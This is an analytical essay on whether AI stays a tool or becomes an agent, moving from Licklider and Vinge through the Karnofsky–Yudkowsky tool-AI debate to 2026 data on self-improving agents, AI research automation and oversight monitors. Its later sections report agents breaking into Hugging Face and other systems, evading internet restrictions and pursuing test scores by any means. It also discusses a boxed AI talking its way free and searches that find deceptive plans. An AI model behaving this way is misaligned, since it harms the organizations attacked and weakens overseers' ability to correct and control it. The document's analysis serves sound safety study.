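In the growth model, people drop out of AI research as soon as machines can do all of it. An older tradition in computing tries to keep people in the work and build machines that raise human ability. Its members disagree about how long this can last, and one of its founders expected it to end.

### Machines built to help people think

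In the spring and summer of 1957, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider kept a record of how he used his working hours. About 85% of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think, by looking up information, plotting graphs or showing an assistant how to plot them. He once calculated for several hours to make six experiments on speech intelligibility comparable, and then needed only a few seconds to learn what he wanted from them. He was the only subject, so the figure is weak evidence about other scientists, but it suggested a division of labour to him.

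In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) proposed that people should set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. At the time, a user explained a problem to a programmer and might wait a week for a printout. Licklider wanted a computer that could turn a hypothesis into a model and test it while the user was still thinking. He took the word "symbiosis" from biology, where it describes organisms that depend on each other to survive, such as the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it.

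Licklider did not expect the symbiosis between people and computers to be permanent. People would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily useful thinking by themselves before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the symbiosis and 15 to use it, though Licklider added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. He accepted something like the tool view followed by something like the singularity, which many people now present as alternatives.

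The engineer Douglas Engelbart, who later invented the computer mouse, worked out the idea in more detail in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). He described an architect designing a house on a hillside with the help of a computer "clerk". The architect enters the walls and windows, and the clerk redraws the view. When he checks whether the windows will dazzle drivers on the road above, the clerk calculates that one will between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about it.

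Engelbart thought that a person's effectiveness depended on a system of tools, language, methods and training, and that native intelligence was unlikely to limit it. He recommended making the quickest improvements first and using the gain in human ability to make the next ones. His first project would be a system to help computer programmers, who could then build better systems. This is the same kind of feedback loop as in Good's argument, except that people are part of it.

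Vinge took up this tradition in his 1993 paper as intelligence amplification, which means raising human ability by joining people closely with computers. He proposed letting human-computer teams enter chess tournaments, and building decision aids that take guidance from users as well as giving them answers. More speculatively, he suggested connecting computers to the developing brains of animal embryos. He considered amplification an easier route to superhuman intelligence than AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind.

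Vinge had also hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be safer, but he came to doubt it. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Humans have evolved to compete, sometimes lethally, and Vinge thought a mind built from scratch might be more benign than an enhanced human one. His worry is a useful correction to the tool tradition, which tends to treat human control as good in itself, because a tool that greatly increases one person's agency can reduce everyone else's.

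The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman brought the tradition up to date in his 2022 book, *Human-Centered AI*. Engineers had often placed machines on a single scale from full human control to full automation, so that any gain in automation seemed to cost people some control. Shneiderman treats the two as separate dimensions and wants designers to aim for a high level of both. A digital camera focuses and sets the exposure automatically, for example, but the photographer still chooses the picture and can override the settings. (It helps that she can see at once whether the picture is any good. An adviser on drug safety is much harder to check.)

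### Five questions

The table compares four arrangements by who does what. The column for the singularity machine assumes a singularity in which people have lost power, which an intelligence explosion might or might not cause.

| | Tool | Collaborator | AI agent | Singularity machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | A person | A person, after discussion with the machine | A person, in broad terms | The machine, or people who can no longer change it |
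| Who chooses the steps? | A person, perhaps from the machine's suggestions | Both | The machine | The machine |
| Who acts? | A person, or the machine on a specific command | Both | The machine | The machine |
| Who judges the result? | A person | Both, with the person deciding | A person, often only at the end | The machine |
| Who can stop the work? | A person | A person | A person who notices in time | Perhaps nobody |

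Suppose a medical charity wants a treatment for a rare kidney disease and can pay for one trial. If it uses AI as a tool, a program ranks forty existing drugs by how likely they are to slow the disease. A committee of doctors rejects the top drug because it damages the liver, and chooses the third. Doctors treat the patients, software calculates the results, and the committee decides whether the benefit outweighs the side effects.

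A collaborator would also question the plan. It might suggest measuring kidney function after one year instead of waiting five years to see which patients need dialysis. The doctors reply that dialysis is what patients care about, and the trial measures both. The program drafts the protocol and monitors the data for signs of harm while the doctors give the treatment. It can recommend stopping the trial, but only the committee can stop it.

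If the charity uses an AI agent, it gives the agent a budget and tells it to find the drug that best slows the disease. The agent selects the drugs, signs up hospitals, orders the doses and assigns each patient to a treatment. The committee receives a monthly report and can halt the trial at any time, but most of what it knows about the trial comes from the agent's reports.

In a singularity, an AI might design a new molecule, predict its effects so well that it skips the clinical trial, and build a successor that is better at pharmacology. It might also stop working on kidney disease because it had found a better use for the money. A committee might still sign an approval form, but its members could not follow the AI's reasoning and would have no good way to tell whether they should refuse.

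When AI moves from tool to agent, the biggest changes are in who chooses the steps and who acts. A person still sets the goal and has the right to stop the work. This is partly why people can disagree about whether the same product is a tool.

### Whether a machine can advise without acting

Vinge thought Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of his ultraintelligent machine. Vinge wrote that such a machine would no more be our tool than we are the tools of "rabbits or robins or chimpanzees". Rabbits could not control us even if they wanted to. But humans had purposes of their own before they met any rabbits, whereas people would build the machine and choose what it works on. AlphaZero plays chess far better than any person and has no aims outside the game it is playing. The comparison alone is therefore not enough reason to expect that a superhuman machine would have its own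 purposes.

Vinge also argued that the engineer Eric Drexler's 1986 proposal to lock such a machine up and use its answers was unsafe. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thinking would take about half a minute of the masters' time. Over several such years, Vinge argued, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set him free.

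Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, rejected the idea that an advanced AI had to be an agent in need of confinement. Karnofsky (2012) criticized the Singularity Institute, the research organization that Yudkowsky had co-founded, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. His model for a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one for the user to follow or ignore. It has no goal of getting the user to go anywhere, so deceiving the user would serve no purpose.

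*Tools versus agents* quotes Karnofsky's definitions, in which a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action A would maximize some quantity P, given a data set D. The agent then carries out A, while the tool displays A in a form the user can understand, together with its likely consequences and other actions that score well. Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate these two steps in nearly all existing software, and that general AI would probably work the same way. On this view, a tool of superhuman intelligence would be neither friendly nor hostile, and could help people work out how to build a safe agent.

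The institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, admitted that it had not answered the point clearly in writing. Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) tried to do so. It mainly argued that such a tool sounds simple only because it is described in English, though Yudkowsky allowed that it might turn out to be the best idea. He objected that Karnofsky had not explained how four parts of the design would work: understanding what the user wants, predicting the effects of actions, searching for good plans, and explaining the chosen plan to the user.

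Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube to illustrate the difficulty of searching. Anyone can count the moves in a given solution, but mathematicians needed 15 years to prove that some positions require at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find an algorithm that solves every position in 20 or fewer. To do this, they invented new methods and wrote programs. A machine that planned better than people would have to be able to do the same, which makes it very different from a route finder.

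Explaining the plan may be harder still. Suppose the machine gives a DNA sequence for a protein that it predicts will cure cancer. People cannot check by reasoning alone that the protein will fold into the right shape, so they have to trust the answer or make the protein and test it. A drug trial lets doctors judge a result they don't fully understand, but there is no such test for advice about whether to start a war.

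Designers must also decide what the machine should maximize when it chooses its explanation. A reader of Karnofsky's essay imagined a patient asking for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine replies that he will certainly die soon. He believes it and takes his own life, so the disease is gone at no cost and the forecast has come true. Yudkowsky pointed out that scoring answers by how good the outcome is doesn't solve the problem, because a false answer might lead the user to a better outcome than a true one. Scoring them by the user's happiness would favour answers that persuade people to take drugs.

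This objection is serious, but it applies to machines scored on what their users go on to do. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) distinguishes advice optimized for results from advice optimized for results conditional on an action. In the patient's case, a conditional adviser would estimate what happens if he takes treatment A, treatment B, or neither. Its score would depend on the quality of those estimates, so steering him towards any option would not raise its score. Drexler warns that competition could nonetheless favour systems whose messages are "perversely appealing", since a company may earn more from advice that people like.

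Bostrom's *Superintelligence* compares four types of system. An oracle answers questions, a genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one, a sovereign acts in the world on an open-ended mandate, and a tool is a system that its designers do not intend to pursue goals. He thought an oracle would be the easiest to confine, and people could easily check its answers to some kinds of mathematical problem. But it would give enormous power to whoever was allowed to ask the questions.

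Bostrom objected that a tool running a powerful search can behave like an agent without anyone intending it. In one experiment he describes, researchers used a program that mimics evolution to design an electronic circuit that would oscillate. The winning design used the tracks on its circuit board as an aerial to pick up radio waves from nearby computers, instead of generating its own signal. Nobody had thought to exclude that solution. A much stronger search through possible plans might find one that involved deceiving its users. Bostrom concluded that it may be safer to build an agent deliberately, because its designers would at least have to specify its goals.

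The argument supports careful limits on what a search may consider, but it less clearly supports building agents. An agent also needs a powerful search, and it can act on a bad plan before anyone reads it. A person who reads the plan first may catch the mistake, but only if the explanation includes the harmful part.

Karnofsky's two-step definition has another weakness. If the steps are easy to separate, the second is also easy to replace, because anyone who has a program that displays the best action can add a few lines of code that carry it out.

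### Whether people would keep choosing tools

Vinge expected competition to defeat any restriction. He thought rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it less able than an unrestricted one, so competitors would favour the dangerous version. A legal ban, in his view, would only ensure that someone else got the technology first.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern developed this argument in 2016. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents have an economic advantage because people mostly want things done, and advice is only a means to that end. A traveller would rather be at her destination than have excellent directions to it. The person who approves each step also becomes a bottleneck as the machine gets faster. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, the company cannot more than double the system's speed without removing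 him.

Vinge proposed that teams of humans and computers play in chess tournaments, and Gwern gives a discouraging account of what happened when they did. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who were not grandmasters left most of the play to the programs and helped them win by choosing between the moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, human mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. People now contribute mostly by preparing openings. However, chess is only one game, with a clear winner, and experiments on other tasks have had more mixed results.

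The economic pressure to remove people from a process depends on how much of its time they take up. In a two-year kidney trial, two weeks of committee meetings are about 2% of the total, so removing the committee would barely speed it up. Drexler similarly argued that competition gives people little incentive to hand over strategic decisions, and that people could guide AI research from outside its fastest loops. This is plausible for a charity deciding which disease to study, but less reassuring for a general facing an automated attack, who may have to make strategic decisions quickly too.

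Gwern also argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools, because choosing actions helps a system to learn. Suppose the kidney trial compares two drugs in 400 patients, and results vary three times as much with one drug as with the other. A fixed design puts 200 patients on each. A program that notices this difference early and can choose which drug later patients get could reach the same precision with 320 patients, 240 of them on the more variable drug. A program that only analyses the data after the trial cannot reduce the number of patients needed.

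Gwern offered a short proof that agents must be at least as good as tools. An agent can always decline to act and work as a tool instead, and it can do better where acting helps. He acknowledged that the proof assumes the agent has enough experience to learn when acting helps. It also compares them only on performance. A trial committee could approve the rule for assigning patients in advance and let the program apply it, which would get the better performance while leaving doctors every decision they care about.

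The same is true of many of Gwern's other examples. He counts it as an action when a translation program chooses which words in a sentence to focus on, or when a system selects its training data. These choices make AI more capable, but a translator who uses the program still decides what to translate and whether the result is acceptable. Gwern's economic argument therefore gives more reason to worry about human agency than his argument about intelligence, though he considered the latter more important.

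Drexler doubted that general agents would be the most useful product. In his model, AI companies develop a growing range of services, each for a definite task, until the services together can do nearly anything at a superhuman level. Some of these services develop new services, so AI research could speed itself up without any single machine that rewrites itself. Agents would be one kind of product among many. Drexler thought a service such as language translation could become superhuman and remain safe, but he did not consider the whole arrangement safe. The risks he listed included empowering bad actors and making dangerous agents easier to build.

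Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, relies less on what the market will favour. His 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence in one system. AI that predicts protein shapes is extremely capable but narrow, and a self-driving car is autonomous but does only one thing. Aguirre would let companies develop powerful tools with one or two of these properties, but not systems with all three. He proposes legal limits on the computing power used to train and run a model, and strict liability for developers who combine the properties.

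Limits that bind every company are the best answer to Vinge's point about competition, because they remove the advantage a company could gain by going further than its rivals. Governments would have to agree to the limits and enforce them on one another, which Vinge thought they would fail to do. Aguirre argues for the limits partly on the grounds that advanced chips are expensive and come from very few manufacturers, so governments could track them. The limits would become harder to enforce if better software made dangerous systems possible with much less computing power.

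### Being an agent and being in charge

The historian Yuval Noah Harari has said on American television that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent", because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. Margaryan (2025), a professor of digitalization at Copenhagen Business School, calls this an error in *AI is not an agent*. She distinguishes three descriptions of AI: a competitor that displaces people, a collaborator that works beside them as a sort of equal, and a tool that serves purposes people choose. She thinks only the description of AI as a tool is correct.

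Margaryan requires an agent to have all four of the abilities that Bandura listed, from intention to reflection, and holds that machines currently have none of them. She rejects the word "collaborator" for the same reason, since true collaboration requires partners who can bear comparable moral responsibility. (She traces the collaborator idea to Licklider but attributes to him a plan for "mechanically-extended man". Licklider took that term from a writer named North and used it for the older arrangement that he wanted to improve on.)

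Much of this disagreement is about how to define agency. Harari requires only that a system make decisions and come up with ideas, and an AI agent that breaks into a website to complete a test has made decisions. Margaryan requires the self-awareness that lets a person ask whether the test was worth passing. Someone could accept both Harari's description of what the machine did and Margaryan's account of what it lacks.

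In *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, the philosophers Josiah Ober and John Tasioulas (2024) deny that AI systems are our equals. They start from Aristotle's view that humans are rational, social animals who flourish by using their rational and social capacities together. They argue that AI systems do not share this nature and are unlikely to in the foreseeable future. They conclude that AI systems should be developed as "intelligent tools", which help people exercise their abilities and do not systematically replace people in work, art, politics or friendship.

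Ober and Tasioulas also draw a warning from Aristotle's attempt to justify slavery, in which he wrongly claimed that some people were natural slaves, fit to be the instruments of others. They think this illustrates the danger of using beings with intellectual abilities comparable to ours as mere instruments. Their view therefore gives a reason not to build such beings, since using them as tools might be unjust even if it were possible.

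People could lose the deciding role to machines even if Margaryan, Ober and Tasioulas are right that no machine is an agent. In 2012, a faulty trading program lost the firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in under an hour, before its staff could work out what was wrong. The program did not intend or reflect on anything. Communications of the ACM's *Three AI Futures* describes a slower version, in which companies and governments automate their services until a customer can no longer ask for an exception or find a person to complain to. The article calls this a likelier route to "human subjugation by uncaring machines" than superintelligence, though its account of customer service is more of a complaint than a study.

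Even if Harari is right that AI is an agent, people would not necessarily lose control of it. A general is an agent too, and in a democracy he takes orders from an elected government. He obeys because of laws, his training, the government's power to dismiss him, and other officers who would refuse to join a coup. Nobody yet knows whether similar arrangements could control a machine much more intelligent than its overseers.

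The writer Narain Batra unintentionally shows how the two disputes get mixed up. In *AI is a tool, not an agent*, he adds that "the challenge will be to keep it that way". Nobody would need to keep AI a tool if it were one by nature, so he must be referring to the practical question of who decides. On that question, he also thinks superintelligence is inevitable and that people must learn to harness it.

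Some defenders of the tool view recognize that calling AI a tool does not protect anyone. Margaryan warns that people may become dependent on their tools and on the logic built into them. Cosmos Institute's *Tool or Tyrant*, which accepts the description of AI as an intelligent tool, warns of a "soft despotism" that weakens people's autonomy without coercing them. Ober and Tasioulas propose a qualified legal right to a human decision, which would bar AI systems from making certain decisions and let people opt out of others or appeal them to a person. This addresses the practical question directly, but an appeal is worth little if the person who hears it always defers to the AI system.

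### The companies' promises

AI companies now also promise that AI will remain a tool, even as they aim for superintelligence. In November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, announced that the division would work towards "humanist superintelligence". He described this as very advanced AI that always serves people, stays within limits and tends to specialize in particular problems such as medical diagnosis or clean energy. He contrasted it with an unbounded, highly autonomous system. The design is close to Aguirre's because it allows high intelligence but gives up some generality and autonomy.

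Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, promised "personal superintelligence" in July 2025. He said it would help each person pursue their own goals, whereas others in the industry wanted to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work. His proposal addresses Vinge's worry about a small elite more directly than Suleyman's does. But an assistant that can identify its user's aims and act on them in every part of her life would need to be very general and very autonomous.

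Both promises are clear that people should set the goals but less clear about who would judge the results. If a medical system diagnosed far better than any doctor, a hospital could require a doctor's signature on every diagnosis and still have nobody able to tell when the system was wrong. Microsoft's limits would also be voluntary, so they face the problem Vinge described, in which a company that restricts its machines risks losing customers to one that does not.

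## What has been observed of AI systems improving and directing themselves

Licklider, Good and Vinge wrote about machines that nobody had yet built. Since 2025, researchers have been able to study AI systems that rewrite parts of their own software, and AI companies have begun to publish figures on the share of their research that AI does. The companies have also given AI agents longer tasks and more freedom, and in the summer of 2026 some agents did things that nobody had authorized.

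### Programs that improve programs

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the "Gödel machine", a theoretical program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change would help. Nobody can produce such proofs for a realistic AI system, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used tests instead in *Darwin Gödel Machine*.

"Darwin Gödel Machine: Open-Ended Evolution of Self-Improving Agents" (2025) describes a system that starts with one coding agent, a language model with software that lets it run commands and edit files. In each round, an agent reviews records of its attempts at a programming benchmark, suggests a new feature for itself, and adds it to its own software. The new version then takes the benchmark. If it can still edit code, it joins an archive of agents that later rounds can start from. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best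 agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems from open-source projects, up from 20% for the original agent.

The changes were ones a competent programmer might make. The original agent could only view or replace a whole file, while a later one could view particular lines and replace particular strings. Other changes let an agent attempt a task several times and use a language model to pick the best attempt. People had fixed the benchmark, the rule for choosing which agent to modify next, and the language model inside the agent (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), so the system got better at using an unchanged model.

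A control experiment suggests that this was recursive self-improvement on a small scale. When the original agent made all the changes, and so never benefited from them, progress soon tapered off. Agents that had improved seem to have been better at making the next improvement. However, part of the measured gain is probably luck, because the agent that scores highest out of 80 on a short test tends to be a lucky one. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set.

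The agents chose their own modifications but did not set the criteria for improvement. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes newer systems that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, which removes one of the restrictions on the earlier agents.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, improves programs that users give it. The user describes the problem and supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores proposed solutions. Language models then suggest changes to the program and go on to modify the best-scoring versions, as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains. This is self-improvement only when the program is used to build language models. In one such case, AlphaEvolve sped up a kind of calculation by 23% on average, which shortened the training of Gemini, the model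 AlphaEvolve runs on, by 1%. It also proposed a circuit that Google built into its next generation of AI chips, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026).

A 1% saving would shorten a 100-day training run by one day. A hundred separate savings of 1% would shorten it to 37 days, but for each one somebody would have to notice the opportunity and write an evaluator. That work can take longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out what to ask AlphaEvolve for, because some of the constraints on their problem became clear only once they saw its answers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a safety project in which AlphaEvolve generated and tested about 2,500 designs. The researchers began with small runs and had to find out why high-scoring programs did worse on measures they had not been optimized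 for. This division of labour between people and machine is close to the one Licklider proposed.

In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) accepts that both systems improve parts of their own machinery but denies that they come close to showing a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. He compares the problem to creating life in a laboratory, where chemists have made many of the components of a cell but cannot get them to sustain one another. The comparison suits the Darwin Gödel Machine, which ran on a model it could not retrain, better than it suits an AI company, whose employees can supply what the machines lack, so progress could speed up a great deal before anyone had built a system that improves itself unaided.

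### The companies' own figures

AI companies also measure how much their ordinary products contribute to the next ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives figures for code. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the R&D Automation Index that Anthropic launched in September. The same month, OpenAI announced in a post called *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". All the results in the table are self-reported by companies that sell the systems they are measuring.

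| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code (Anthropic) | Share of the lines added to the company's main codebase that its records attribute to Claude | Low single digits before February 2025; more than 80% in May 2026 |
| Training-code task (Anthropic) | How many times faster Claude can make a program that trains a small AI model, with the same checks for correctness | About 3 times in May 2025; about 52 times in April 2026 |
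| R&D Automation Index (Anthropic) | Share of AI research and development in which Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises | Under 1% in February 2026; 26% in August 2026 |
| Automated research intern (OpenAI) | Whether a system can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction | Reached in September 2026, according to OpenAI |

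Claude writes 80% of the lines of merged code, but engineers still direct it and review what it writes, so the figure does not measure its share of the work. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, an organization that evaluates the abilities of AI systems, tried to work out the real gain. Kwa (2026) starts from a standard economic formula,

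U = M^β

where M is the increase in code, β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI, and U is the increase in a researcher's total output. If researchers spent half their time coding, eight times as much code makes them √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. The figure is lower if AI writes longer programs to do the same job. Kwa estimates that if its code is 1.8 times as long, the gain falls to about 2. (He notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.)

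Research as a whole speeds up by less than each researcher's work does, because experiments also need chips. Kwa cites an estimate in which the overall pace grows as U^0.55 if the supply of chips stays fixed, where U is the gain per researcher. A 2.8-fold gain per researcher would then make research only about 1.8 times as fast. This fits Anthropic's own assessments. In April 2026 the company judged that AI's contribution was "well short of" a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. In its Risk Report that August, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but did not believe it was twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

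These assessments are hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside review of an earlier Risk Report, warns that staff surveys about productivity are difficult to calibrate. METR had found this problem in an early 2025 experiment, where open-source programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR also criticizes Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that research accelerates substantially before it is fully automated.

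The training-code result is the most impressive number in the table but probably the least informative. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times faster, so Claude is clearly far better than people at this task. But the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting program was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speedup in real training. People also set the goal and the measure of success in advance. The task shows superhuman performance on one part of AI research, which could contribute to self-improvement but is not itself an example of it.

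The R&D Automation Index comes closest to measuring what an intelligence explosion would need. Its scale runs from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. By August, more than 90% of Anthropic's work had reached at least AL3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction. The 26% in the table had reached AL4. No area had reached AL5, which would require AI to identify a problem, solve it, and put the solution into use.

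A modest improvement in Claude could have caused the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months if many tasks were already just below the line between AL3 and AL4, so the rise need not mean that Claude became 26 times as useful. The index also does not measure whether the work got done faster. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from internal records, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the risk of having AI evaluate AI.

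OpenAI's claim is even harder to assess. Its "intern" works on tasks that people have already defined, and Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. In July, OpenAI had also advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol helped train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the model's 81-page system card, which describes its abilities and risks, does not mention this.

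### Research without a score to improve

An AI system can try thousands of variations on a program if a computer can score them. Much research can't be scored this way, so somebody has to decide what evidence would answer the question and recognize when an approach has failed.

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment testing whether a weak AI model could supervise the training of a stronger one, a problem that matters if people are ever to supervise machines more capable than themselves. Anthropic scored each method by how much it closed the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents came up with the hypotheses and designed every experiment, but people had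 chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Anthropic adds that the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

Kirgis and colleagues tested an AI agent on research without scoring rules. They found two teams whose papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, were not yet public, and gave each team's research question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and access to the internet and computing power. The teams then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. One paper scored 2 out of 6 overall and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

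The two agents did all the engineering without help, and their initial ideas were close to those of the human researchers. They then tested the ideas on small or artificial datasets, decided that the ideas were wrong, and presented this as a finding. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. As instructed, they got reviews from other AI systems, which identified many of the problems that the human graders later raised. None of the reviews recommended acceptance, even after dozens of revisions. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their papers, and finished with hours left and more than half of their credit unspent. They also exceeded the conference's page limit.

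This evidence covers only two papers, and the graders knew that a machine had written them and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and found nearly all the same failures. They planned further tests with newer models, and these results do not show where the limit will be in a year. The results do suggest that Anthropic's agents had done much better because they always had a measure of how much of the gap they had closed, which let them tell which ideas were worth pursuing.

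Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgment directly. It collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked each what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's. Suggestions from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, were judged better 51% of the time, and those from Mythos Preview 64% of the time in April 2026. This selection favored the models, since the researchers had chosen badly in every case. In 127 other cases where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. The improvement between models is more informative than either percentage, and it suggests that their judgment was also getting better.

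Anthropic argues that AI could speed up progress even if it never acquires good judgment, because most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. People could then spend nearly all their time choosing research directions. Klainerman replies, in effect, that this describes progress within an existing framework. He asks what measure a program could have followed to get from Newton's mechanics to general relativity. Both could be right, since improving existing methods might make AI much more capable without anything like a new theory of physics. The growth model's r is meant to capture how far such improvements would take AI, but nobody knows its value.

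### How long a task an agent can finish

The best-known measure of self-direction, meaning how much an AI agent can do without help, is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to an agent. The agent's time horizon is how long those people take on tasks that the agent completes half the time.

According to Anthropic, the time horizon was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. It had been doubling every seven months, but more recently had been doubling about every four months. The individual values are less certain than the trend. For example, METR's recalculated table of January 2026 lists 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For Mythos Preview, METR could only establish a minimum of 16 hours, because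 its tests contained too few longer tasks.

An agent with a 16-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks that would take a person 16 hours. It may also finish those tasks much faster than a person, so the horizon does not show how long it can safely be left alone. If the risk of failure were the same for every hour's worth of work, the agent would complete 80% of five-hour tasks but only 25% of 32-hour tasks. The tasks are also more clearly defined than most jobs, with a clear goal and a way to check the answer.

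The rising time horizon in METR's tests shows that an agent can make a longer series of decisions before a person needs to step in. It is not evidence that agents choose their own goals, because METR's researchers set every goal in the tests. It also does not show self-improvement, since people did most of the work that produced the better models.

### How much people delegate

People do not have to use all this ability. Anthropic's Economic Index, a study of how customers use Claude, divides conversations into augmentation, where a person and Claude work together, and automation, where Claude simply does the task. In the first edition, 57% of conversations were augmentation and 43% were automation, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025).

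The split between automation and augmentation is a weak measure of who is in charge. Someone who tells Claude to translate a letter and sends the result has automated the task but chosen its goal. If someone discusses a career change with Claude for an hour and then does whatever it recommends, that would count as augmentation, even though Claude had more influence on the outcome. In January, Anthropic (2026) added a measure of how much autonomy people give Claude, based on Claude's own answers to questions about conversations from November 2025. The same report found that Claude succeeded less often as tasks got longer, which gives people a practical reason to keep checking its work.

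Programmers appear to have delegated the most to AI systems. According to Anthropic, users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Claude Code used to ask for permission before each action. The Daily AI Digest's *D.A.D. Week In Review* (2026) reports that from 14 August 2026, a program that classifies actions as safe or unsafe approves most of them automatically for many subscribers, unless they change the setting. These subscribers have moved from using a tool, where a person performs or approves each action, to using an agent that they can stop if they notice a problem.

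The same change has happened inside Anthropic on a larger scale. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's busiest internal platform. An automatic monitor checked each action before the agent took it. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or at least 21,000 of the more than one billion decisions that month. A separate system flagged about 100,000 records of agents' work a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases went to a person, according to Raj in *AI is now building AI*.

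People look at roughly one flagged record in 2,000. They can still intervene in any of them, but they depend on other AI systems to show them where to look. The low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents rarely attempt anything unsafe, or that the monitor misses some of what they attempt.

### Agents that exceeded their instructions

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face involved many more agents than first reported. METR investigated the following month and found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had exchanged messages and files without permission, and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. No one had told them to cooperate. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored.

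At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organizations during badly configured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI also found that an agent in a training run had got around restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot.

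The agents in the later incidents, like those at Hugging Face, chose steps that nobody had foreseen or approved, but there is no good evidence that any of them chose their own goals. An unapproved step can still serve an assigned goal, as when a student breaks into an examiner's office to see the marking scheme in order to pass the exam.

This is only partly reassuring. OpenAI ran the July test to find out what the agents could do, but training had rewarded them for high scores. An agent that pursues the score by any available means has a goal that came from people but is not the one they intended. Whether the agents had chosen the goal themselves made no difference to the organization whose systems they entered. It matters most afterwards, when developers try to correct the goal. They can try to fix a badly specified goal by changing the rewards and restrictions, but a machine with its own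 aims might have reasons to resist the correction.

None of the incidents is an example of self-improvement either. The closest is the agent in the training run that OpenAI stopped. Its model was changing while it acted, but OpenAI's training procedure was making the changes. If that procedure had rewarded the agent for getting around its restrictions, later versions might have done so more often.

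### Pauses and calls for a slower pace

People could still stop these systems, but they did not always notice in time. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

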